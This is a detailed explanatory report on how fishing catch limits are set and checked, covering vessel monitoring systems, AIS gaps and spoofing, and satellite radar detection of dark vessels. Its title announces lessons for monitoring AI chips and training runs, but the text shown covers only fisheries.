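# Vessel tracking, observers and satellites as checks on fishing limits, with lessons for monitoring AI chips and training runs

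## What a catch limit is and what has to be checked

A catch limit is a cap on the weight or number of fish that vessels may take from a stock, usually in a year. A stock is a population of one species that managers treat as a unit. A country can set and enforce the limit alone for fish that stay in its waters. But tuna, swordfish and many other valuable species cross borders and spend much of their lives on the high seas, outside any country's waters, so governments have to agree on a limit and then check whether everyone's vessels keep to it. Fisheries officials call this checking "monitoring, control and surveillance" and do it with satellite trackers, observers, cameras, patrol boats and port inspectors.

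Vessel owners have good reason to exceed a catch limit, because they keep the full value of an extra tonne while everyone who fishes the stock shares the loss. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons, after a 1968 essay by Garrett Hardin. Webster, in *Beyond the Tragedy in Global Fisheries*, accepts the logic but argues that it explains too little. Better technology and the schooling habits of fish can keep a fishery profitable long after the stock has begun to shrink, so the owners of powerful fleets feel no loss and governments act late. A limit that works also makes cheating more profitable, because there are more fish to catch.

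### Setting and dividing a limit

Governments agree on most of these limits in regional fisheries management organizations (RFMOs), treaty bodies that make binding rules for a sea area or a group of species. Their members include coastal states and countries whose fleets travel far to fish. Five RFMOs handle tuna, and the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission (WCPFC) covers the world's largest tuna fishery. WCPFC's *Understanding Regional Fisheries Management Organizations (RFMOs)* puts worldwide final sales of tuna at about $42 billion a year and the Pacific's share of the catch at about 68 percent. Under the United Nations' *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement*, only states that join an RFMO or agree to apply its rules may fish the stocks those rules cover.

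The Pew Charitable Trusts' *How the International Community Regulates Fisheries Across the Ocean* (2025) describes how catch limits are usually set. A scientific committee assesses the stock and recommends a catch. Member governments then negotiate, and in most cases all of them must agree. Even then, a member can lodge a formal objection and win an exemption. Stock assessments are uncertain, which leaves room for bargaining. Pew, a charity that campaigns for stricter fishing rules, believes this bargaining has often produced limits far above what is sustainable. Many RFMOs are therefore moving to management procedures, also known as harvest strategies, in which members agree in advance on a goal for the stock and a formula that turns new data into a limit.

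A formula can set the total catch without settling how it is shared. The WCPFC's procedure for South Pacific albacore, a tuna, was first run in 2026 and set a limit of 56,096 tonnes a year for 2027 to 2029, according to PINA's *Pacific albacore catch limit set at 56,096 tonnes, but allocation unresolved* (2026). Coastal states wanted shares for each national zone and for the high seas. Participants at an October workshop expected some mixture of zone shares and flag shares, which go to the country that registers the vessel, but could not agree on proportions. PINA's *WCPFC23 closes with progress on bigeye tuna and interim arrangements* (2026) reported that the commission's annual meeting closed in December with only an interim arrangement. The choice affects checking as well as money, because an official can audit a flag share by adding up what one country's vessels caught, but needs to know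 where fish were caught to audit a zone share.

Western Atlantic bluefin tuna has a completed division. The responsible RFMO is the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas, or ICCAT. For each year from 2026 to 2028, ICCAT (2025) set a total of 3,081.6 tonnes and split it as follows:

| Member | Annual quota (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| United States | 1,509.98 |
| Japan | 762.39 |
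| Canada | 623.72 |
| Mexico | 171.34 |
| United Kingdom (for Bermuda) | 7.09 |
| France (for St Pierre and Miquelon) | 7.09 |

The total includes dead discards, the fish that crews throw back dead. A member that catches less than its quota can carry some of the remainder into the next year. For the three largest quota holders, the limit is 10 percent of their initial quota. If a member exceeds its quota, the full excess is deducted from a later quota. After two overshoots in a row, the deduction may rise to at least 125 percent of the excess, and ICCAT may recommend that other members restrict imports of that member's bluefin. Some quotas apply to individual vessels. When Albania presented its 2026 plan for the separate eastern bluefin fishery, the chair of the ICCAT (2026) panel asked for the quota of each vessel over 24 metres.

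Members can still disagree about which catches count toward a limit. The United States told ICCAT in 2026 that it would report recreational catches but count only commercial ones against its western bluefin quota. The European Union's *EU Comments* (2026) rejected that reading of the rule. Better tracking cannot settle such a dispute, because both sides could accept every catch figure and still disagree about whether the United States had stayed within its quota.

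### Flag, coastal and port states

Three kinds of state have authority over a fishing vessel, depending on where it is. The flag state is the country that registers the vessel. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2023) defines it as having exclusive power to make and enforce law for the vessel on the high seas, although treaties let other states do some of the checking. The coastal state controls fishing in its exclusive economic zone (EEZ), which reaches 200 nautical miles from shore. The port state is the country where the vessel goes to land fish or take on supplies, and it can inspect the vessel or turn it away.

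On the high seas, the flag state is therefore responsible for most of the work. The United Nations agreement obliges it to license its vessels, keep a register of them, collect their positions and catches, verify those catches, investigate alleged violations and impose penalties that take away any profit from them. Inspectors from another party may board a vessel on the high seas. If they find clear grounds to suspect a violation, they must notify the flag state, which normally has three working days to respond and may handle the case itself.

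This gives the job to a government with weak incentives to do it well. Patrols, observers and prosecutions cost the flag state money, and strict control may reduce its fleet's income, while every country that fishes the stock shares the benefit. Some owners seek out lax oversight. Oceana's *Whose Flag is it Anyway?* describes how companies find it by registering vessels in foreign countries under flags of convenience. The 1993 FAO Compliance Agreement, which the UK government (2019) reprinted, already named reflagging as a way to avoid conservation rules. In 2026 the European Commission studied open registries and found that they undermine EU policy, according to The Pew Charitable Trusts' *The European Union Can Curb Illegal Fishing by Closing Vessel Registration Loopholes* (2026). Other countries pay to pursue the vessels that flag states fail to control. Hakai Magazine reported a proposal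 by Ford, of Australia's national science agency, and colleagues to let coastal states recover some of that cost from the flag state.

The audits have the same dependence. Under WCPFC's *CMM 2023-01*, a rule for tropical tunas, China's longliners (vessels that fish with a long line of baited hooks) had a limit of 9,596 tonnes of bigeye tuna. A member passes the audit if it has reported its total and the commission's secretariat can verify the figure and confirm that it is within the limit. Comparing the total with the limit is trivial, but the strength of the audit depends on whether the secretariat has any evidence about the catch that did not come from the member.

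### What each type of rule requires a checker to know

Of the limits on fishing, a catch limit takes the most information to check. The checker needs the weight of each species caught by every vessel that shares the quota. If the rule counts discards, this includes fish thrown back at sea.

An effort limit caps fishing activity, such as vessels, days or hooks. The Parties to the Nauru Agreement, eight Pacific island countries, limit fishing days in their waters through vessel-day schemes, as WCPFC's *Conservation and Management Measure for Bigeye, Yellowfin and Skipjack Tuna* (2025) notes. Days are far easier to count than fish, and a tracking unit does most of the counting. But the amount of fishing per day or per vessel can rise. In March 2026 PINA reported a WCPFC finding that the number of hooks in the water had risen substantially over the years although the number of vessels had fallen.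 The fleet would have complied with a cap on vessels throughout that period, even as it set more hooks.

To check compliance with a closed area or season, a checker needs the vessel's position, the time and some evidence that it was fishing, since it may have a right to sail through. Some closures also require evidence of which species the crew was trying to catch. For example, ICCAT forbids directed fishing for bluefin on the spawning grounds in the Gulf of Mexico.

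Checking gear and size rules requires seeing the deck or the fish. In the Pacific, purse seiners, which close a large net around a school, may not fish during certain months near fish aggregating devices (FADs), which attract fish (RNZ, 2023). A vessel's track can suggest that it set its net, but the track is poor evidence of whether a FAD was beside it. To check a minimum size, such as ICCAT's 30 kilograms or 115 centimetres for western bluefin, somebody has to weigh or measure the fish.

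Negotiators can trade one type of rule for another, but the trade changes what has to be checked. *WCPFC23 to decide bigeye Tuna catch limits and Fishing rules* (Ligaiula, 2026) summarizes a paper for the WCPFC's 2026 meeting that gave two combinations with the same long-term effect on bigeye. One allowed longliners 50,000 tonnes and purse seiners nine months of FAD fishing in EEZs, and the other allowed 20,000 tonnes and twelve months. The second combination removes the need to verify a three-month closure, but it relies more on a tight longline quota that vessels have more reason to exceed.

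### Five questions about any piece of fishing

Most of these rules come down to five questions: which vessel it was, where it was, when it was there, what it was doing, and how much of which species it took. The serious violations listed in the United Nations agreement fit these questions closely. Fishing without a licence and hiding a vessel's identity concern which vessel it was. Fishing in a closed area or season concerns where and when, and using illegal gear concerns what the vessel was doing. Misreporting a catch and fishing after the quota has run out concern the amount taken.

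The question of quantity differs from the other four because it covers all of a country's fishing, including the trips that nobody watched. A single good photograph may prove that a vessel fished where it should not have, but no single observation can prove that a country stayed within its quota.

### How vessels cheat

Breaches of these rules are commonly called illegal, unreported and unregulated (IUU) fishing. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization defines these terms in a plan of action (FAO, 2001). Illegal fishing breaks a country's laws or the RFMO rules that bind the flag state. Unreported fishing is fishing that a vessel fails to report, or misreports, in breach of the rules. Unregulated fishing includes fishing that ignores an RFMO's measures, by vessels with no nationality or with the flag of a non-member. It also includes irresponsible fishing where no measures exist. Some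 unregulated fishing breaks no international law, so the term IUU covers more than cheating.

The main ways to cheat on a limit exploit different questions:

- Unlicensed vessels rely on nobody knowing which vessel is there. An owner may leave the vessel off every register or give it another vessel's name.
- Fishing in closed waters works when officials cannot establish where a vessel was, or when, or cannot show that it was fishing and not just passing through.
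- Under-reporting exploits the question of how much. The vessel may have a valid licence and an honest track, and the false number appears only in the logbook.
- Naming the wrong species exploits the question of which species. The total weight can be correct while a crew records fish from a scarce quota as a similar species with quota to spare.
- Unrecorded discards hide both what the crew was doing and how much it caught. A crew can throw back small or cheap fish, dead, and save its quota for better ones. Port inspectors never see them.
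- Transfers at sea, or transshipment, move the catch to another vessel before anyone ashore has weighed it. Once a carrier has mixed fish from several boats, it is hard to say which vessel caught them, where, or how much each one took. ICCAT bans such transfers outright for western bluefin.

A vessel that holds a licence and transmits its position every hour of the trip can still under-report its catch, give false species names and discard fish without recording it.

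### What each method can answer

The table compares the main methods on the five questions, assuming that the equipment works and that nobody has tampered with it or bribed the people involved. Two methods track vessels. A vessel monitoring system (VMS) reports a vessel's position to the authorities by satellite, usually in confidence. The automatic identification system (AIS) is an open radio broadcast designed to prevent collisions.

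| Method | Which vessel? | Where? | When? | Doing what? | How much of which species? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VMS | Yes | Yes | Yes | Inference from the track | No |
| AIS | As broadcast | Yes, while on | Yes, while on | Inference from the track | No |
| Satellite radar and images | Rarely | Yes | At the moment of the image | Rarely | No |
| Vessel's own logbook | Yes | Crew's word | Crew's word | Crew's word | Crew's word |
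| Human observer on board | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Estimate, for the fishing watched |
| Cameras (electronic monitoring) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in view | Counts and many species, for the footage reviewed |
| Boarding at sea | Yes | At the boarding | At the boarding | Gear and recent activity | Fish on board, roughly |
| Supervision of transfers at sea | Both vessels | Place of transfer | Time of transfer | The transfer only | Estimate of the fish moved |
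| Port inspection | Yes | From records | From records | Gear on board | Yes, for fish landed |
| Catch documents | As declared | As declared | As declared | As declared | Declared weight, for comparison along the trade |

The tracking methods answer the first three questions well but can't answer the last, since a vessel's position doesn't show the weight in its hold. Port inspection has roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. An observer comes closest to answering all five, but only for the trips the observer joins and the hours spent watching. Checking a catch limit therefore takes at least two methods, and someone has to compare their results.

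### When the limit itself is too high

Checking can show whether vessels kept to a catch limit, but it cannot make the limit safe for the stock. ICCAT's formula for western bluefin gave 2,568 tonnes a year for 2026 to 2028. The members adopted 3,081.6 tonnes, which is exactly 120 percent of that figure and the largest catch that does not count as an exceptional circumstance under their protocol. In its press release, ICCAT (2025) nonetheless described the new limits as based on the current management procedure. All six members could stay within their quotas and together still catch a fifth more than the formula allowed. This excess does not prove that the stock will decline, but if it did, observers and satellites could not detect the problem.

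RFMOs vary a good deal in how they manage fishing. A study that Georgetown University publicized scored 16 of them on 100 indicators, from catch limits to compliance, and the average score was 46 out of 100. Yet the WCPFC rated all four of its key tuna stocks as not overfished after a record total catch in 2024, according to PINA. Such ratings depend on checks of reported catches, because scientists use those reports to help estimate stock size. If crews hide part of the catch, the error can pass into the next assessment and then into the next limit.

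## Tracking licensed vessels with vessel monitoring systems

Officials need to know where a vessel went before they can check what it caught, and for licensed vessels they rely mainly on vessel monitoring systems (VMS). Fisheries agencies began VMS trials in about 1991, and all five tuna regional fisheries management organisations (RFMOs) now require it. VMS tracks only vessels that carry a working unit, so it misses those that fish without a licence.

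### From the vessel to the fisheries centre

The unit is a sealed device on board that combines a GPS receiver with a satellite transmitter. At set times it fixes its position and sends a short message to a communications satellite, which relays it to a ground station. The station's operator forwards the message over a secure line to the flag state's fisheries monitoring centre, and in some regions to the RFMO's secretariat. The equipment is cheap for a commercial vessel. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Vessel Monitoring Systems and their Role in Fisheries Management* (2016) put the price of a standard unit at about $1,000 or less.

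A basic report contains the unit's identification number, the date and time, and the latitude and longitude. *FAO Technical Guidelines for Responsible Fisheries* (Marshall and Gallagher, 2019), a reissue of guidance from 1998, describes one common format in which the position takes up 39 bits, about as much data as five letters of text. This locates a vessel to within 0.04 of a minute of latitude, or about 74 metres. Some units also send speed and course, but many leave them out because they require a second packet of data, which doubles the airtime cost, and software ashore can estimate both from the last two positions.

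Officials infer from a vessel's track whether it is fishing, since nothing in this message shows it. A speed below three knots is one sign. A trawler's track often crosses itself within a small area, while a longliner may travel one way to set its line and back the other way to haul it. The inference is more reliable for ruling fishing out, since a purse seiner steaming at 12 knots cannot be fishing at that moment. Marshall and Gallagher doubted that VMS data alone would persuade most criminal courts that a vessel had fished, but thought it could justify a search warrant or guide a patrol.

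### Who receives the positions first

In a flag-state system, a vessel reports to its own government, which passes on whatever the rules require. In a central system, the RFMO's secretariat receives the report at the same time as the government, or soon afterwards through an automatic link. *RFMO Vessel Monitoring Systems* (Koehler 2022), written for the International Seafood Sustainability Foundation, a coalition of seafood companies, scientists and conservation groups, compared ten regional bodies and found that only the WCPFC and the South Pacific's RFMO for non-tuna species had central systems.

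The case for the flag-state system is mostly about secrecy and authority. The location of a good fishing ground is commercially valuable, and Marshall and Gallagher named the fear of revealing it as a major source of industry opposition to VMS. Under the flag-state system, a fleet does not have to trust an international office with its positions, and the flag state already has legal power over its vessels.

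One argument for a central system is that flag states have a weak incentive to scrutinize their own fleets. A secretariat with its own copy of the data can notice that a vessel has stopped transmitting without waiting for the flag state to report it. Koehler recommends full or partial centralization for this reason, and because scientists can then use the data too. Centralization also saves money, since, as the Pew brief points out, one transmission copied to every authorized user costs less than a separate transmission to each.

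A coastal state may learn little from a VMS run by flag states. Under Indian Ocean Tuna Commission (IOTC) rules, it hears about a suspected poacher through VMS only if the vessel's own government reports it. IOTC's *On the Vessel Monitoring System (VMS) Programme* (2025) requires a flag state to email a coastal state when one of the flag state's vessels first appears in the coastal state's EEZ on a trip, if the vessel has no permission to fish there and is not just passing through. The coastal state must keep the data confidential and destroy it once the flag state has explained what the vessel was doing and the data has no further use for compliance.

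Seychelles objected to this in a proposal, IOTC's *On the Vessel Monitoring System (VMS) Programme* (2026), arguing that nobody outside the receiving governments can verify VMS data in real time. Seychelles wanted vessels in other countries' waters to broadcast publicly by AIS as well. Members deferred the idea in May 2026, according to IOTC (2026), partly because crews have good reason to switch AIS off in waters with pirates. But they backed using budget savings for a voluntary regional pilot, in which vessels report to the secretariat every four hours. IOTC (2025) had listed Australia, Seychelles and the Philippines as the volunteers. The commission first called for a pilot satellite system by January 2004. Members have since built national systems, but a regional one is still at the pilot stage.

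Even a central system leaves much of the work to the flag state. At the WCPFC, a vessel that misses two reports in a row appears in a daily email to its government. Officials can then mark the vessel as in port, outside the area or in its own national waters, or upload the missing positions. The secretariat can detect missing reports itself, but it usually depends on the flag state to explain them. The flag state also investigates when another member alleges a VMS violation. WCPFC's *Annual Report on the Commission Vessel Monitoring System (VMS)* (2026) says that flag states found no infraction in most of these investigations and that only a few ended in warnings or sanctions.

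### Intervals, vessel sizes and broken units

The table compares five regions, using Koehler's survey and the Indian Ocean's 2025 rule. IATTC's *Vessel Monitoring System (VMS)* (2023) replaced the resolution that Koehler described for the eastern Pacific, so the eastern Pacific row gives the rules as they stood in 2022. IATTC is the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission, and CCAMLR is the body that manages fishing around Antarctica.

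| Region | Vessels covered | Usual interval | Who receives positions | If the unit fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western and central Pacific (WCPFC) | All that fish on the high seas | 4 hours; 30 minutes for purse seiners during FAD closures | Flag state and secretariat together | Manual reports every 6 hours; return to port after 30 days, or 45 in exceptional cases |
| Atlantic (ICCAT) | Over 24 metres; over 15 metres if licensed to fish beyond national waters | 2 hours; 1 hour for purse seiners | Flag state; also the secretariat for eastern bluefin | Manual reports at least daily; repair within a month; no new trip until repaired |
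| Indian Ocean (IOTC) | 24 metres and over; smaller vessels if they fish outside their own EEZ | 4 hours | Flag state; also the secretariat for pilot vessels | Manual reports every 4 hours; repair within a month or, on a longer trip, at the next port |
| Eastern Pacific (IATTC), 2022 | 24 metres and over | 4 hours for longliners; 2 hours for others | Flag state; from 2023 also the secretariat, in batches up to 90 days late | Repair within a month or, on a longer trip, at the next port |
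| Southern Ocean (CCAMLR) | All licensed vessels | 1 hour | Flag state, then the secretariat: within 4 hours for some exploratory fisheries, otherwise up to 10 working days after the vessel leaves | Manual reports every 4 hours; repair within two months; no new trip until repaired |

For the Southern Ocean, Koehler gives an interval of 15 minutes in one place and an hour in another. The delays in the fourth column matter as much as the intervals, because a secretariat that receives a track 90 days late can compare it with a logbook but is too late to send a patrol boat to intercept the vessel.

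Size thresholds exist mainly because small vessels have less money and room for equipment. The WCPFC phased in its system for that reason, after members reported that some small vessels were struggling to comply. But a 24-metre threshold gives owners a reason to build vessels just under that length. The Atlantic and Indian Ocean rules partly address this by covering smaller vessels once they leave national waters. Koehler would go further and cover every high-seas vessel of at least 20 metres, plus any smaller one that can operate beyond its own EEZ.

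The rules for broken units involve a harder trade-off. Units do fail at sea, and an owner can lose much of a trip if the vessel is ordered back to port. But a lenient rule lets a crew use a broken unit to hide. The Indian Ocean rule is lenient on long voyages. If a unit fails during a trip of more than a month, the owner doesn't have to repair it until the vessel enters a port. The flag state must contact the vessel after 12 hours without data, and if this happens more than twice in a year, it must have an official examine the unit for tampering. The Pacific rule sets a firm deadline instead.

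Some fisheries bodies are stricter where a gap in tracking would do the most harm. If a vessel's tracking unit fails inside ICCAT's closed area for bigeye and yellowfin tuna, the flag state must order the vessel out at once. During FAD closures, the WCPFC does not let purse seiners use manual reports instead.

### What a four-hour interval can miss

Suppose a purse seiner reports at 08:00 from five nautical miles outside a closed area. It steams in at ten knots and reaches the boundary at 08:30. A typical purse-seine set takes about three hours, so the crew has the net back on board by 11:30. The vessel then steams back to where it started and sends its next scheduled report at noon. The fisheries centre receives two identical positions, both outside the closed area. If its software calculates speed from consecutive positions, the vessel seems to have drifted all morning.

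If the vessel reported every two hours, its 10:00 report would place it inside the closed area halfway through the set. That one position wouldn't show whether it was fishing or passing through, but it would give an official a reason to ask. If it reported every 30 minutes, about six reports would show it almost stationary inside the area. Even a two-hour interval can miss a shorter visit, such as an hour spent moving a FAD.

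This trick works only if the crew knows when the unit will report. Marshall and Gallagher's checklist for approving a unit therefore includes whether people on board can tell when it transmits. Most modern units also accept commands from shore, so an official can request a position unexpectedly or shorten the reporting interval as a vessel nears a boundary. Pew notes that airtime costs rise in proportion to the number of reports, which is the main argument against short intervals for all vessels.

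Koehler recommends that vessels report their positions at least every two hours, citing how long a purse-seine set takes. The four-hour rule in the Indian Ocean and the WCPFC's rule outside FAD closures both require less frequent reports. A four-hour interval is easier to justify for longliners, which take much longer to set and haul their gear.

### Tampering and false positions

Marshall and Gallagher describe five ways to defeat a VMS unit. They differ most in what an official ashore would see.

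| Method | What the fisheries centre sees | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Cover the antenna or disconnect its cable | No reports | The silence; a later message from the unit giving the time of the break; broken seals |
| Cut the power | No reports, or an emergency message if the unit has its own battery | The silence; the unit's messages; broken seals |
| Take the unit off the vessel | A normal track | Broken seals; a sighting of the vessel somewhere else |
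| Copy the unit's identity onto a second unit | A normal track | A sighting of the vessel somewhere else |
| Feed the unit a false position | A normal track | Broken seals; an independent fix on the unit; a sighting of the vessel somewhere else |

Covering the antenna was the most common way to block the signal when the source was written, and a bucket is enough to do it. Metal-based paint is less conspicuous but harder to remove. Either way, the monitoring centre knows within hours that something is wrong, although it can't tell a covered antenna from a blown fuse. Repeated blocking may reveal a pattern, for example if the unit always fails near the same boundary.

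The three methods that leave a normal track are more dangerous, because nothing prompts anyone to check. Some satellite networks can locate a unit without its GPS. The Argos network uses the Doppler shift, the change in a signal's frequency as the satellite moves past. Comparing that position with the one the unit reports could expose a false GPS signal. It would not expose a copied unit or one that the crew had moved to another boat, because that unit really is at the position it reports. To catch those, someone has to inspect the seals or see the vessel.

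Marshall and Gallagher thought that copying a well-built unit or feeding it false positions would cost too much to be worthwhile. They based that judgement on the electronics of 1998, and they gave no figures for how often any of the five methods was used.

When a unit fails, someone has to report the vessel's positions by email, telephone or radio, and a captain can give a false one without tampering with the equipment. The Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission now lets flag states upload up to 300 positions at a time, as much as 31 days late. Software checks the entries for errors but cannot compare them with a separate record of where the vessel was. Some of these uploads are genuine satellite data that reached the national system but not the commission's, so a manual entry is weak evidence of cheating. Nor does it reliably show where the vessel went, unless the flag state can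 produce the original satellite record. Between January 2025 and April 2026, 196 vessels from eight fleets had positions entered this way, including 58 from the Philippines and 47 from China.

### The Pacific system in 2025 and 2026

The WCPFC, which has published unusually detailed figures on its system, had 3,264 active vessels on its register in 2025 and tracked 2,104 of them, or 64 percent. The other 1,160 were not necessarily evading tracking, because some registered vessels do not fish in the region in a given year and others stay in national waters, which the system covers only for the 17 members that have asked for it. Members reported that 959 vessels had not fished beyond their national waters in 2025, but their returns were still incomplete when the secretariat compiled the data in May 2026.

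Comparing the number of vessels tracked with the number that fished is more useful. Japan reported that 355 of its vessels had fished beyond its national waters, but the commission tracked only 313 Japanese vessels. According to the WCPFC report, a mismatch like this may mean position reports are missing or vessels were fishing in EEZs the system does not cover. The totals alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

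Many gaps have ordinary technical causes. Technicians may have set up a unit for the wrong satellite region, or a large data transfer may time out. The secretariat also regularly finds vessels whose positions are not reaching it, but whose governments had not noticed because the national system was still receiving them.

From January 2025 to April 2026, 92 percent of position reports arrived within the required 90 minutes. The monthly figure fell to 73 percent in July 2025, when a software fault delayed processing without losing any data. This is a good result for the satellite link, but it measures only delay, so it does not capture reports that are missing because a vessel's antenna was covered.

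Members reported that 1,503 vessels fished beyond their national waters in 2025. For 392 of them, about a quarter, the commission had received no inspection report on the tracking unit since 2011. Of those 392, Japan accounted for 261, the Philippines for 67, China for 49 and South Korea for 15. Flag states only have to audit a representative sample, so an uninspected unit is not necessarily a violation, and some governments may have inspected units without reporting it. But seals are the main protection against moving a unit to another boat, and they are of little use if nobody checks them.

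Inspectors could start with vessels that already have a problem, such as the 24 that had manual position reports and units nobody had audited since 2016. Of those 24, 14 belonged to Taiwan's fleet.

### What VMS changed

The clearest benefit of VMS is that it helps governments direct their patrols and inspectors. A patrol aircraft with VMS data can identify the licensed vessels on its radar and use its fuel to check the others. Port officials can learn when a vessel will arrive and meet it without warning. Governments can also share VMS data with each other. By 2016, the 17 members of the Pacific Islands Forum Fisheries Agency were sharing the positions of nearly 1,500 foreign vessels licensed to fish in their waters, according to Pew.

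It is harder to say how many violations VMS has prevented. Marshall and Gallagher wrote that agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United States had observed a strong deterrent effect, but they gave no violation rates from before and after. Such rates would be hard to interpret anyway, because VMS may deter crews from entering closed areas but also helps officials detect those who still do. Recorded violations could rise while real ones fall. A fair test would need an independent count, such as aerial surveys of the same closed area, done the same way before and after vessels carried the units. The evidence for deterrence in closed areas and licensed zones is therefore mostly the experience of enforcement agencies, which had an interest in defending the system but also knew their fleets well.

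VMS makes it riskier to fish in the wrong place, which gives cheats an incentive to switch to other methods. Crews can still under-declare their catches or, as Marshall and Gallagher recognized, attribute them to an area where they have quota to spare. An owner can also leave the licensed fleet and fish without a unit. VMS records don't measure either response, so they can't be used to test the sceptical argument that VMS has mostly moved cheating elsewhere.

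Marshall and Gallagher suggested restricting each trip to a single management area to make the vessel's track more useful for checking catch limits. The track can then show that the vessel fished nowhere else, and port inspectors can weigh the whole catch and count it against that area's quota. The restriction inconveniences crews who follow fish across boundaries, and it does nothing about fish they discard or transfer before reaching port.

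## Finding vessels that do not report

Analysts look for vessels that VMS misses by detecting vessels with satellites and then crossing off those they can identify from position reports. Analysts outside government get those reports almost entirely from the automatic identification system (AIS). A detected vessel that matches no public broadcast is called a dark vessel.

### AIS and how it differs from VMS

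An AIS transmitter broadcasts a vessel's identity and GPS position by radio every two seconds to three minutes. Nearby ships, shore stations and satellites can receive the message, whereas VMS reports go only to the authorities. AIS broadcasts are also far more frequent than VMS reports. A purse seiner making a three-hour set between two VMS reports would broadcast its position over AIS at least 60 times, although satellites would not receive every message.

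The main weakness of AIS is that crews can often switch it off legally. In *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022) note that the International Maritime Organization's AIS rules exempt fishing vessels, so any obligation has to come from elsewhere. South Korea requires AIS on fishing vessels over 10 tons. Taiwan has required it on those over 20 tons since January 2022, apparently with no penalty for leaving it off. Kroodsma and colleagues knew of no such rule for Chinese or Seychelles vessels.

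### Gaps and false broadcasts

A gap in a vessel's AIS track may mean that the crew switched off the transmitter. Ford, Peel and colleagues (2018) give two other causes in *Detecting suspicious activities at sea*: too many ships transmitting in one area, and poor equipment on the vessel or at the receiver. According to *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific*, most unseen fishing activity in that region had technical causes such as thin satellite coverage, and deliberate disabling accounted for only 11 to 16 percent.

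Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, tried to identify deliberate gaps in AIS data from 2017 to 2019. They kept only gaps of at least 12 hours, more than 50 nautical miles from shore, in places where satellites normally received over ten positions a day from each vessel. They classed a gap as deliberate if satellites had received at least 14 positions in the 12 hours before it, because the transmitter was then working well and somebody had probably switched it off. On a labelled test set, 86 percent of the gaps that this rule flagged were deliberate.

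The rule flagged 55,368 gaps by vessels from 101 flag states. These gaps hid 3.2 percent of fishing vessels' time in the waters studied if each gap is capped at two weeks, and 6 percent if gaps are counted in full. Among major gear types, tuna purse seiners had the largest share of their time hidden, at up to 21 percent.

The locations of the gaps suggest several motives. Many gaps occurred where refrigerated carriers were loitering and may have hidden transfers of catch. Many others occurred about 200 nautical miles from shore, where most EEZs end. The *Oyang 77* disabled its AIS nine times beside Argentina's EEZ before the coast guard caught it and charged it with fishing illegally inside the zone. But purse seiners also disabled AIS near pirate waters off West Africa and in the Arabian Sea, possibly to avoid attack. US trawlers off Alaska probably disabled it to hide good fishing grounds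 from competitors, while the US government still tracked them by VMS.

A gap in a vessel's AIS signal can wrongly suggest illegal activity. In one case, a fishing vessel switched off its AIS but left on a second transmitter attached to its gear, which revealed that it had met a carrier. The vessel's flag state confirmed that the two had transferred fish, and both had permission.

A crew can also leave the transmitter on and broadcast a false position or another ship's identity, which is called spoofing. Analysts can look for one identity in two places at once, or for messages that break the AIS timing protocol. They can also check a satellite image of the reported position. If a 100-metre ship broadcasts from where radar shows empty water, the broadcast is probably false. This test is weak for smaller vessels, because the radar images that Kroodsma and colleagues used missed about a quarter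 of the vessels broadcasting AIS, nearly all of them shorter than 60 metres.

### Four ways to detect a vessel from orbit

| Method | What it senses | Smallest vessel | How often it passes | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar (Sentinel-1) | Radar pulses that the vessel reflects | About 15 metres | About every 6 days with two satellites, 12 with one | Small wooden or fibreglass hulls, rough seas, sea ice, vessels close together |
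| Optical images | Reflected sunlight | 5 to 10 metres in the sharpest images in wide use | Every 5 days for Sentinel-2; roughly daily near coasts for Planet | Cloud, haze, darkness |
| Night lights | Lamps on deck | Depends on brightness, not length | Every night | Unlit decks, cloud, moonlight |
| Radio signals | The vessel's own radar and radio transmissions | Any size, if it is transmitting | Depends on the operator's satellites | Switching the transmitters off |

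Radar is the main tool for finding these vessels because it works at night and through cloud. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) measured how well the European Space Agency's Sentinel-1 satellites detect vessels by checking which ships with AIS showed up in the images. The software found more than 95 percent of vessels over 50 metres and around 80 percent of those between 25 and 50 metres, but the rate fell steeply below 25 metres. Sentinel-1 also skips most of the open ocean, so researchers generally need another satellite for radar images of the high seas. Kroodsma and colleagues used Canada's RADARSAT-2 and calculated that about 70 well-placed images a week could cover half of the world's longline fishing.

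Optical images can show smaller boats. In images from the satellite company Planet, each pixel covers three metres, so a boat 5 to 10 metres long appears as a few pixels. Vargas Poulsen (2026), in *Ask Global Fishing Watch*, explains that software easily confuses such a boat with sun glint, a whitecap or another boat's wake. The world's more than 2 million small fishing vessels rarely use AIS, so a method that finds them would fill a large gap in vessel tracking even if it produced many false alarms.

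Night-light images work best on boats that use powerful lamps to attract squid, because these crews cannot turn off the lamps without giving up their way of fishing. Radio detection has a similar advantage because it picks up navigation radar. Crews lose little by switching off AIS, but if they also switch off their radar, they may not notice another ship at night or in fog. A radio signal does not identify the vessel, so analysts still have to link it to an AIS track. *Pairing AIS with RF* (2026) treats that link as a separate research problem.

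### From a bright spot to an unexplained vessel

Turning a radar image into a list of suspect vessels takes five steps, and Paolo and colleagues describe the first four in detail.

The first is detection, in which software looks for pixels much brighter than the sea around them. A pixel of brightness x counts as a detection when x > μ + nσ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the surrounding sea's brightness. The researchers set n between 14 and 24, adjusting it for each satellite and period so that the software always found about 60 percent of vessels between 15 and 20 metres long. A neural network then rejected false detections and estimated the length of each remaining object.

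Next, analysts remove fixed structures and noise. An object that appears in the same place in image after image is probably an oil platform, a wind turbine or a rock, but removing such objects also removes ships that stay at anchor for a long time. The team discarded everything within a kilometre of shore and in areas with sea ice. Radar also misplaces moving objects, so a car on a coastal highway can appear to be at sea, more than a kilometre from the road. The team excluded the places where such cars would appear, which removed about 1 percent of detections.

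Matching is the hardest step. The image captures one moment, but the nearest AIS message may have come minutes or hours earlier or later. A simple method, which *Satellite Imagery and AI* (2023) describes for a monitoring platform called Skylight, pairs detections with AIS positions so as to minimize the distances between them. Paolo and colleagues instead gave each possible pair a score:

score = p × L_detect × L_match

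Here p measures how likely the vessel was to have moved to that spot, based on how vessels of its type and speed usually move. L_detect is the chance that the radar would have detected it, and L_match measures how well its known length fits the length in the image.

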